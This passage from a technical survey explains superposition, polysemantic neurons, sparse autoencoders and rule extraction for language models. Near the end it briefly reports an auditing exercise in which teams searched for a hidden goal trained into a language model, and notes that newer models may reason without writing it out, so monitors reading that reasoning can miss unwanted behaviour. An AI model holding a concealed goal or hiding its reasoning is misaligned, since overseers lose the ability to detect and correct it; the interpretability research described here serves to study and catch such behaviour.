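h₂ = 0.87x₂ − 0.87x₃

On a graph with h₁ across and h₂ up, feature 1 points to the right, and features 2 and 3 point to the upper left and lower left. Any two of the directions are 120 degrees apart. If the columns of W hold these directions, then h = Wx, and the network recovers the features with

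x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx)

Each entry of WᵀW is the overlap between two directions, which is 1 for a direction with itself and −0.5 for two different directions. The recovered value of feature 1 is therefore ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃), and the other two features are recovered the same way. The table shows the results when every feature present has a strength of 1.

| Features present | h₁ | h₂ | Recovered features |
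|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single feature exactly, whatever its strength, because ReLU removes the negative readings for the other two. When two equally strong features are active together, it recovers each at half strength. If one is less than half as strong as the other, the weaker one disappears from the output. All three at equal strength produce the same hidden activity as none, so no decoder could distinguish the two cases.

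The first unit responds to all three features, positively to one and negatively to the others. The second responds to features 2 and 3 in opposite ways. An extractor that counts a unit as on when its activation is above zero would write

- h₁ ← x₁ ∧ ¬(x₂ ∧ x₃)
- h₂ ← x₂ ∧ ¬x₃

Both rules are correct, but feature 3 has no unit of its own. Both units are off when only feature 3 is present, just as they are when no feature is present.

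Rotating the axes separated the concepts in the earlier toy network with two concepts, but it can't separate the three features here. A unit responds to every feature whose direction is not at right angles to its axis. For a unit to respond to only one feature, its axis would have to be at right angles to the directions of the other two. In a plane, those two directions would then lie on one line, but they are 120 degrees apart. Each unit therefore still responds to at least two features after any rotation.

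Rules about directions do better, though they need three directions in a space with two axes. If a feature counts as present whenever its recovered value is above zero, the three rules are right for seven of the eight combinations of equally strong features and wrong only when all three are present.

Sharing is worthwhile if the features rarely occur together. Suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present independently with probability p. A network that gives each of two features its own unit can only guess the average of the third, which costs an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The shared arrangement costs

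1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³

because it makes errors only when two or three features are present. This is the smaller cost whenever p is below 1/3. At p = 0.1, sharing costs 0.0165 and leaving out a feature costs 0.09, but at p = 0.5 the costs are 0.56 and 0.25.

### Letting training choose the directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks of this kind to see which arrangements they would learn. Each feature was 0 with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to reproduce its input through a narrower hidden layer:

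x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training minimised the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

In one experiment, 20 features had to pass through five hidden dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network kept only the five most important. As features became rarer, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, starting with the less important features. A version without the ReLU kept only the top five, however rare the features were.

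Rarity matters because most of the damage from overlap occurs when features are present together. If 20 features are each present 1% of the time, two or more occur together in only about 1.7% of cases. When just one is present, ReLU makes negative overlaps harmless. A negative bias also removes small positive overlaps, although it weakens the features that are present.

The change from one arrangement to another can be sudden. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and a single hidden dimension, varying how often the features occurred and how important the second one was. The network either ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored the two features in opposite directions. Each arrangement has its own loss, and the best one changes where two loss curves cross. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind found an exact solution for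 a version without biases, which revealed another arrangement: when both features are common and important, the network may give them nearly the same direction, so that it can't distinguish them.

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the networks often arranged features in regular shapes. The researchers measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

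Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. In the 120-degree example, this gives 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share of a dimension per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
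| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A layer can contain several such groups at right angles to one another, so features in different groups do not interfere. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these neat shapes were partly a peculiarity of their toy model.

Features that tended to occur together usually got perpendicular directions, or neighbouring ones if there was too little room. With even less room, the network kept only the sum of two such features, which is their first principal component. Principal components, which Elman had used to study a grammar network, therefore describe a layer well if its features are common and correlated, but less well if it has many rare features.

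### From shared dimensions to mixed neurons

The hidden units in these first models have no special status, because rotating W changes each unit's mixture of features but leaves WᵀW, and therefore the outputs, unchanged. Elhage and colleagues also added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that each unit applied a nonlinear function, as the units studied by rule extractors did.

Features then tended to line up with neurons. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when features were common. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several, and some networks contained both single-feature and multi-feature neurons. However, the hidden ReLU did not help this network with its task, and the network bypassed it wherever possible.

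A harder task required the network to calculate the absolute value of every feature. If features don't share neurons, each one needs two ReLU neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. Networks with 40 neurons and 100 features learned to handle more than 20 when the features were rare enough. Many of the neurons that responded to several features had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for the others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that most excite such a neuron would conclude that it had a single meaning, a mistake people had already made with language models.

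Whether training finds such a solution also depends on which measure of error it minimises. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 experiment in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 features. When training minimised squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When it minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. In every pair tested, moving one feature's activity to the neurons that represented another made the second feature the strongest output. Each feature therefore had its own pattern of activity over shared neurons, as the 1986 definition requires.

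### Olah's distinction and the 1986 definition

Olah's 2023 essay divides distributed representations into composition and superposition, and uses four codes for coloured shapes from Simon Thorpe (1989). One code mixes both strategies. It represents green with one pair of active neurons and square with another, so colours combine freely with shapes although no neuron stands for a single colour or shape.

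Such mixtures are possible because real features rarely occur in every combination. Twenty features that can be present in any combination need 2²⁰ states, and therefore 20 on-or-off neurons. If at most two are present at once, there are only 211 combinations, which eight neurons can represent. Olah describes the combinations that never occur as holes that can hold other features. However, a network needs a nonlinear function to read such a code.

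The 1986 definition covers both strategies, and Hinton and colleagues gave examples of both. Their representation of apes uses composition, with one part of the pattern common to all apes and another distinguishing chimpanzees from gorillas. Their word-set units are closer to superposition, because there can be considerably fewer units than words.

Coarse coding, in which broadly tuned units jointly record a position, is harder to classify. It can distinguish more positions than it has units, but each unit covers neighbouring positions. Hinton and colleagues wrote that coarse coding is useful only if the required effect of a feature is roughly the average of its neighbours' effects. In the toy networks of 2022, unrelated features can share a dimension if they rarely occur together. Unlike a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, a broadly tuned unit still has a meaning that a person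 can state.

The two accounts also differ on whether overlap is useful. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that perpendicular patterns would prevent interference but would also remove automatic generalisation. In the toy models, overlap between independent features is a drawback of fitting more features into the network.

Olah calls a third kind of distributed representation, a rotated version of an ordinary one, trivial because rotation doesn't change the geometry. But rotation did matter for rule extraction. The earlier toy network that mixed two concepts in two units had no superposition in the modern sense, yet on-or-off rules for its units lost one of the concepts. Elhage and colleagues likewise noted that every neuron can help represent every input even if there are no more features than dimensions.

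### Few features or many

Craven, citing Weigend, had described the reverse case, in which a network uses many hidden units for a smaller number of derived features. Which case applies depends on the task, the width of the layer and how often the features occur. A readable network for MONK-1, the robot classification task, needs only four intermediate features. A layer with ten hidden units has room for all of them, so any mixing must have another cause. Language models, by contrast, can make some use of a very large number of rare facts. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with a modest public presence. A model may store information about them even though each presumably appears in far fewer than one in a million tokens (the words or parts of words that a model processes).

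When features outnumber units, the network may represent only some of them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that a narrow layer represents some features and barely represents the rest, even when all are equally common and important. As the layer widens, the number of represented features rises until a phase transition, after which the network represents them all.

Weight decay also affects how many features a network represents. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, varied it in toy networks with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions. With strong weight decay, the networks represented roughly as many features as they had dimensions, while a setting that encouraged feature directions of length 1 led them to represent nearly all the features. Many researchers in the 1990s used weight decay, partly to make networks easier to read. It may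 also have reduced superposition, though nobody measured this at the time.

Both descriptions can fit the same layer. Suppose a layer has ten units. Five each represent a feature that is present half the time, and the other five share 20 features that are each present once in 1,000 cases. If every feature has a strength of 1 and occurs independently, the five common features account for more than 99% of the total squared activity. By the 95% criterion that researchers used to count effective hidden units, the layer would have only five patterns and half of it would seem unnecessary, but removing the other five units would lose 20 features.

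### Other causes of mixed neurons

Polysemantic neurons don't by themselves show that a layer represents more concepts than it has units. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies how a loss function can favor superposition, but treats superposition as only one form of polysemanticity.

Chance can produce mixed neurons even when every feature could have its own neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* credits Lecomte and colleagues with showing this in simplified networks. Random starting weights may tilt several features toward the same neuron, and training that encourages sparse activity, or adds noise, may keep them there. If, for example, ten features each settled at random on one of ten neurons, between two and three neurons on average would have more than one feature. The remedy would be different starting weights or different training, since the layer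 is already wide enough.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemanticity to the choice of coordinates. If "noun", "singular" and "animal" have perpendicular directions, rotating the axes makes each neuron respond to several of them without changing the information. This explains polysemanticity well in layers whose axes have no special role, but less convincingly in the paper's own example, a neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds to both lipstick and wild boars. ReLU gives the axes there a special role, and Bau and colleagues found detectors for far fewer concepts after rotating such axes at random.

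Some apparent mixing comes from the inputs or the measurement. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron may seem to respond to several concepts because the same word form names them all, as "bank" does. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) adds that splitting words into parts can give one token different meanings in different contexts. It also found that in the language model GPT-2, the most active 30% of neurons for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, well above the roughly 30% expected by chance. But neurons that are very active on any text would appear in both groups, so the overlap does not show that the shared neurons have unrelated meanings.

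Researchers have not measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Someone who wants readable rules needs a different remedy for each cause. A change of axes is enough for a rotated code, but superposition requires finding more directions than the layer has dimensions.

### Evidence from language models

The features in a toy model are known in advance, but researchers have to decide what counts as a feature in a language model. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. A language model's output layer has a direction for every token, often more than 50,000 in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. They examined open models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. From the lengths and overlaps of the token directions, they concluded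 that the models are in superposition. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, so a typical overlap is about 0.03 in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

Their toy model also predicted that the part of the prediction loss that depends on width should fall as 1/m when superposition is strong. Across the language models, it fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. This supports the theory, although many randomly chosen directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The measurements also cover only the output layer, where the number of tokens makes some overlap unavoidable, so they don't show that hidden neurons in earlier layers are mixed for the same reason.

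Evidence about those layers comes largely from methods that search for more directions than a layer has dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats the interpretable directions found by one such method, sparse autoencoders, as direct evidence of superposition. These methods can split one feature into several, which weakens the evidence because we don't know that each direction is a separate feature of the network.

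*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) suggests that the directions for some features overlap because their meanings are related, so forcing them to be perpendicular could distort the concepts. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with features that had human ratings, and links it to Hinton and colleagues' argument that similar things should have similar patterns. Overlap between two directions therefore does not show that a layer has too few dimensions to keep its features perpendicular.

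### Features that need more than one direction

The theory assumes that each feature is a single direction and that the feature's strength is the distance along it. The days of the week do not fit easily on a straight line, because Sunday leads back to Monday. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days and the months in separate circles. Mistral and Llama use these circles for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday. A rule based on only one axis of the circle would group unrelated days together.

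A circle of days suggests that the points between two days also mean something, such as a time late on Monday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in an early layer and moved the activation along it in equal steps. The activations in later layers and the output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days.

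Times of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted for an event. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. Activations from ordinary text also clustered around the seven days, with almost none in between.

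The regions where small changes had little effect extended outwards from the centre like spokes, one for each day. When a sentence left the day uncertain, the activation mainly moved along a spoke rather than towards the next one. The days therefore behave partly like seven overlapping directions in a plane, each with its own strength, as in the toy models. If the directions were evenly spaced, neighbouring ones would overlap by 0.62, and a decoder with a bias just below −0.62 could still pick out a single day at full strength. But seven separate directions would not explain why the days are in calendar order, which the models use to count forward from Monday.

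## Feature dictionaries and rules written over them, 2023 to 2026

Writing a separate rule for each feature in superposition requires finding more directions than the layer has units, without knowing the features in advance. Since 2023, researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders to find these directions. Some have begun to write if-then rules again, now about the learned directions rather than individual units.

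### Sparse coding in the 1990s

The main idea behind feature dictionaries dates from the 1990s, the same decade as the rule extractors. Bruno Olshausen and David Field (1996) learned a sparse code for natural images, which described each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a learned collection, or dictionary. The patterns looked like short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the stimuli that excite many cells in the brain's primary visual cortex. Their 1997 article covered overcomplete dictionaries, which have more patterns than a patch has dimensions.

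Sparse coding relies on each input using only a few features, rather than on perpendicular axes as principal components do. If features rarely occur together, most activations lie near a few lines, one for each feature, and sparse coding can look for those lines. Craven's 1996 thesis on rule extraction came too early to use this method, but researchers who extracted rules later in the decade could have tried it on hidden units.

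### One activation vector, step by step

A sparse autoencoder applies the same idea to a network's activations. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the mathematical template is that of classical sparse coding, with activations in place of images. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the equations, which in simpler notation are

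f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the list of activations in one layer, and f lists the strength of each dictionary feature. The columns of D are the features' directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The matrix E and the biases b and c are also learned. A common version of the training loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Training keeps every direction at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

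Take the earlier toy layer with two units and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose training has found these directions and the rows of E equal the columns of D. Each entry of b is −0.1, c is zero and λ is 0.2. The layer's activations are (−0.4, 0.69), which is feature 2 at strength 0.8.

The encoder first computes the overlap of the activations with each direction, which gives −0.4, 0.8 and −0.4. Adding the biases gives −0.5, 0.7 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero and leaves f = (0, 0.7, 0), so the dictionary represents the state with one feature, although both units were active. The decoder multiplies d₂ by 0.7 and returns (−0.35, 0.61). The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.14, so the loss is 0.15.

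The recovered strength is slightly too low. A strength of 0.8 would reconstruct the activations exactly, but its loss would be 0.16. Leask and colleagues note that this kind of penalty suppresses feature strengths and worsens reconstruction, which is why several later designs replaced it. One of them, TopK, keeps the k strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero.

Without the penalty, training would not favor the simple description. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every strength leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The strengths (0.5, 1.3, 0.5) also reproduce the activations exactly, but their penalty is 0.46.

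Sparsity isn't always enough to identify individual features. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

### The first dictionaries for language models

In 2023 two groups, one led by Hoagy Cunningham and the other by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models. Both found features that people could often interpret and seemed to have a single meaning. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary of features might contain the model's "true features". They also found that a feature could split into several in a larger dictionary. For example, one feature that responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

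Later, at Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries with neurons in *Circuit Tracing*, using language models to judge how interpretable each was. They ignored neuron activations below a threshold, which made the neurons easier to interpret because strong activations are clearer than weak ones. At every threshold, the dictionaries did substantially better on the combination of interpretability, sparsity and reconstruction error.

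A dictionary feature still has no label when it is learned. People usually label it by reading the passages that activate it most, a practice that Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown to be unreliable for single directions in BERT.

### Rules for attention features

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) objected that labels based on such passages are subjective and often incomplete. They proposed symbolic rules derived mainly from the network's weights, and cited the 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues as part of the idea's history. The main vision studies of 2013 to 2020 had not linked their work to that earlier research.

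They studied GPT-2 small, a transformer. Models of this kind have feedforward layers, which process each token separately, and attention layers, which move information between tokens. An attention layer has several heads. For the token at position t, a head computes a weighted average over that token and all earlier ones:

yₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ W_V xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activation vector at position i, and W_V is a matrix of learned weights. The attention weights aₜᵢ add up to 1, and each is proportional to

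exp(xₜᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xᵢ)

where W_Q and W_K are two more learned matrices. Friedman and colleagues used one dictionary to describe the activations before the head and another to describe its output. They then calculated two numbers. If k and q are the directions of two input features, and u is the encoder direction of an output feature, then

value score of k = uᵀ W_V k

attention score of q and k = qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K k

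The value score measures how much k raises the output feature when the head attends to a token with k. The attention score measures how strongly a token with q attends to a token with k. Different combinations of these scores produce three kinds of rule.

A skip-gram rule has the form "k … q → u", where the dots stand for any words in between, as in "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". Such a rule arises when both scores are high. In GPT-2's first attention layer, one feature mostly follows the rule "If … then". Another covers many contexts related to cars, so its description is a longer list of word pairs joined by "or".

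An absence rule states that a word prevents a feature from becoming active. One first-layer feature responds to "com" at the end of a web address, after "://", unless "twitter" also appears. The value score of "twitter" is −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so "twitter" hardly lowers the feature directly. Instead, it draws attention away from "://", because "com" attends more strongly to "twitter" (0.097) than to "://" (0.079).

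As a constructed example, suppose that "com" gives "://" a total score of 2 and five other tokens a score of 0. "://" then receives e²/(e² + 5), or 0.60, of the attention. Adding "twitter" with a score of 3 reduces that share to 0.23. Let the value of "://" be 1, that of "twitter" −0.06 (roughly the same ratio as in GPT-2), and that of the other tokens 0. The input to the feature then drops from 0.60 to 0.19 when "twitter" is added, and about nine tenths of the drop comes from the attention that "://" loses.

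People who read only the passages that most activate this feature are unlikely to discover the rule, because those passages don't contain the word that matters.

A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. For example, one first-layer feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. Attention can count if it divides its weight between the repeated word and a fixed token at the start of the text. If the start token has a score of 4 and a value of 0, and each "games" has a score of 2 and a value of 1, the attention output is 0.12, 0.21 and 0.29 for one, two and three occurrences. A cut-off at 0.25 then gives the rule "at least three occurrences", which is similar to the "at least m of n" rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted.

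#### Finding and testing the rules

The input dictionary had 24,576 features, so there were about 600 million possible pairs for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 features that attended to it most strongly. They ranked the remaining 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pair's attention score would change the output feature on sample text.

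The skip-gram rules were tested on 100 randomly chosen features for each head. A feature was predicted to be active if any of its rules applied. For most features, about 100 rules gave a good description. Ranking the rules by gradients reduced the number needed to cover the cases where a feature was active, but produced more false positives. Features in higher layers needed more rules than those in early layers, and the rules still fitted them less well.

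Half of the test examples were the passages that activated a feature most, and the other half were random passages in which it was inactive. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that random passages rarely resemble the active ones, so the test seldom detects a rule that is too broad.

Absence rules were common. The lowest of the paper's several counts found them for just over a quarter of first-layer features, and the share grows in higher layers. In ordinary text, 5 to 25% of the examples that fitted a skip-gram pattern also contained a word that could suppress the feature. Inserting that word into passages that activated first-layer features made the features less active, and each extra copy reduced their activity further. Skip-gram rules alone are therefore sometimes wrong in a predictable way. The paper gives a few examples of counting rules but does not search for them systematically.

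#### Where the rules fail

This is decompositional extraction with dictionary features in place of hidden units, and it has some of the same difficulties. Each input vector corresponds to a single word only in the first layer. Rules for later layers have to refer to the outputs of earlier layers, which makes the patterns longer, and the method ignores the feedforward layers in between. The output features still have no formal names of their own.

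Each rule also assumes that one feature at each of two positions determines the result. Friedman and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which "If" and "then" attract each other but the distance between them weakens the attraction. The rule would depend on a balance of several scores, as a hidden unit's rule depends on a balance of weights. They also searched for input features that both attract attention and raise the output, although different features may have these two effects.

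The number of rules is also a problem. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, each with an output dictionary of 2,048 features. At 100 rules per feature, describing every head would take about 29 million rules. That is too many for anyone to read, even though clear names for the conditions make each rule readable.

### Attribution graphs and decompositional rules

Ameisen and colleagues reduced this burden by explaining one prompt at a time. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but approximates the outputs of a model's feedforward layers instead of reconstructing activations. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the feedforward output of that layer and all later ones. The largest dictionary had 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

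An attribution graph shows which features were active on a given prompt and how they affected one another. The edge from feature s to feature t has the strength

A = aₛ w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the weight of all the direct paths from s to t. The input to each feature is the sum of the edges that lead to it. The graph also has nodes for the words of the prompt, for the possible outputs, and for whatever part of the activations the features fail to reproduce.

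In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contained separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promoted their first letters, and from those features to "DAG". Reversing the activations of a word's features weakened the features for its first letter.

Another graph traced how Haiku calculated 36 + 59. One path estimated the size of the sum, while another used a feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 to promote an answer ending in 5. Such a feature reads like an extracted rule. But reversing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, and reversing those for the final 9 changed it to 91. The first result ends in 8, as 9 + 9 would suggest, but the same pattern would make the second end in 2, from 6 + 6, so the simple account is incomplete.

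A rule covers all the inputs that meet its conditions, while a graph accounts for one input and leaves out features whose absence mattered. The five-input unit with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9 is an example. When only x₁ and x₂ are true, a graph shows contributions of 6 and 4, which with the bias give a net input of 1. It has no edge from x₅, because x₅ has an activation of 0, although the unit would turn off if x₅ became true. The matching rule, y ← x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₅, requires x₅ to be false.

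| | Decompositional rules of the 1990s | Rules for attention features | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they describe | Hidden and output units | Dictionary features of a head's output | Features that replace the feedforward layers |
| Where the names come from | Inputs, outputs or a starting theory | Words, in the first layer | Labels that people write after studying each feature |
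| Range | All inputs | All inputs | One prompt |
| Main omission | Many small weights | Feedforward layers | Why each token attends to others |

Ameisen and colleagues also looked for weights between features that would apply to every prompt. With millions of features, two that are never active together may still have a large weight between them, and this interference made many of the strongest connections hard to interpret. Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together helped, but it changed which connections looked important and handled inhibition poorly. When the researchers kept only features active on addition problems, most connections made sense.

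Graphs are also large, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after the less important parts are removed. A completeness score, out of 1, measures how much of the influence comes from features rather than from reconstruction errors or removed parts. For one acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

The whole dictionary can also replace the feedforward layers without any correction for errors. For the 18-layer model, this replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The fidelity of rules in the 1990s often exceeded 90%, but those networks usually chose between a few classes, while a language model chooses from a large vocabulary. The test set excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.

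### Different dictionaries for the same network

Rules over features would be easier to trust if every training run produced the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether this happens. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. A program then paired the features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions.

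By this standard, the dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Features found in more dictionaries tended to have better explanations, but many features found in only one also had good ones. One run can therefore miss interpretable features that another finds. Because the dictionaries differ, two sets of rules for the same network could use largely different terms. In contrast, Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared pronunciation networks whose weights differed but whose descriptions were nearly the same.

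The size of the disagreement depends on the method. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Older designs that penalize total activation strength were more stable than TopK. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap. Stable features may still be wrong, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

Leask and colleagues questioned whether there is a correct set of features for sparse autoencoders to find. They called a set canonical if it was unique, complete and made of features that could not be divided further. To test completeness, they added individual features from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768, both trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction of the layer's activations, so they held information it lacked. The larger dictionary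 had 657 such features, including one for "make sure".

Larger dictionaries may be more complete, but they can also merge features that a smaller one keeps apart. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes, for which a dictionary could have three colour features and three shape features, or nine features for the combinations. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each at a strength of 1. Two separate features have a total strength of 2, while a single "blue square" feature halfway between them needs a strength of only 1.41 for the same reconstruction. The training penalty on total strength therefore favours the combined feature, even though combining them adds no information.

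When features combine color and shape, a rule about blue things needs the condition "blue square or blue circle or blue triangle", which doesn't cover a new blue shape. With separate features, the rule needs only the condition "blue".

To look for such combinations in GPT-2, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from the first. The second autoencoder described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 features. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, had parts including science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions.

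Paulo and Belrose still recommended treating dictionaries as practical ways of dividing up a layer's activity, and Leask and colleagues recommended trying several sizes for each task. Friedman and colleagues suggested learning the dictionary and the rules together, so that training would favour features with short rules. This would build readability into training, as earlier methods did, but Craven's objection to special training would apply only in part, because the network itself would not change.

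### Reconstruction errors and practical results

A dictionary may leave out information that the network uses. The usual test replaces a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. Leask and colleagues report the result as a share of the loss recovered. A score of 100% means the model predicts as well as it did with the original activations, and 0% means it predicts no better than when the layer's activations are all set to zero, or to their average.

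| Dictionary size | Mean squared error | Loss recovered, compared with zeros | Loss recovered, compared with averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 97.8% | 96.7% |

These percentages can make a dictionary look better than it is. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A full set of rules would require using several autoencoders at once, which could reduce performance further.

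Leo Gao, who had worked on large sparse autoencoders, largely agreed and called the comparison with zeros misleading. Setting a layer to zero damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good beside it. If the normal loss is 3 and the loss with zeros is 13, recovering 97.8% of the difference still leaves a loss of 3.22. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also thought the criticism seemed true but noted that converting a loss into computing power is hard. Nanda guessed that dictionaries could be useful anyway.

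A plausible label is also weak evidence that a feature is part of the network's computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, which for a feature dictionary would include a comparison with a random network.

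Practical results were mixed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reported that DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving this work lower priority. The article cited this as support for its argument that the whole approach rests on a flawed assumption.

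Dictionary features did better in an exercise from about the same time, in which several teams looked for a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a language model. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25* reports that a later comparison of eight techniques found that studying the training data and dictionary features worked best. However, keyword searches required some idea of what to look for. One team found the goal without using features, but it had access to the training data, which outsiders often lack.

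Peng, Movva and colleagues, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), defended dictionaries for a narrower purpose in their 2025 paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. A researcher who already has labelled examples of a concept can look for its direction without a dictionary, as Fong and Vedaldi did with images. A dictionary is more useful to someone who doesn't yet know which concepts to look for. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, instead argues for returning to the network's own neurons.

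### The position in late 2026

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described the team's new focus on solving immediate problems and measuring progress by experiment.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey wrote that the team had aimed to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Decompositional rule extraction had the same aim for much smaller networks. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve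 more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only that reasoning may miss unwanted behaviour.

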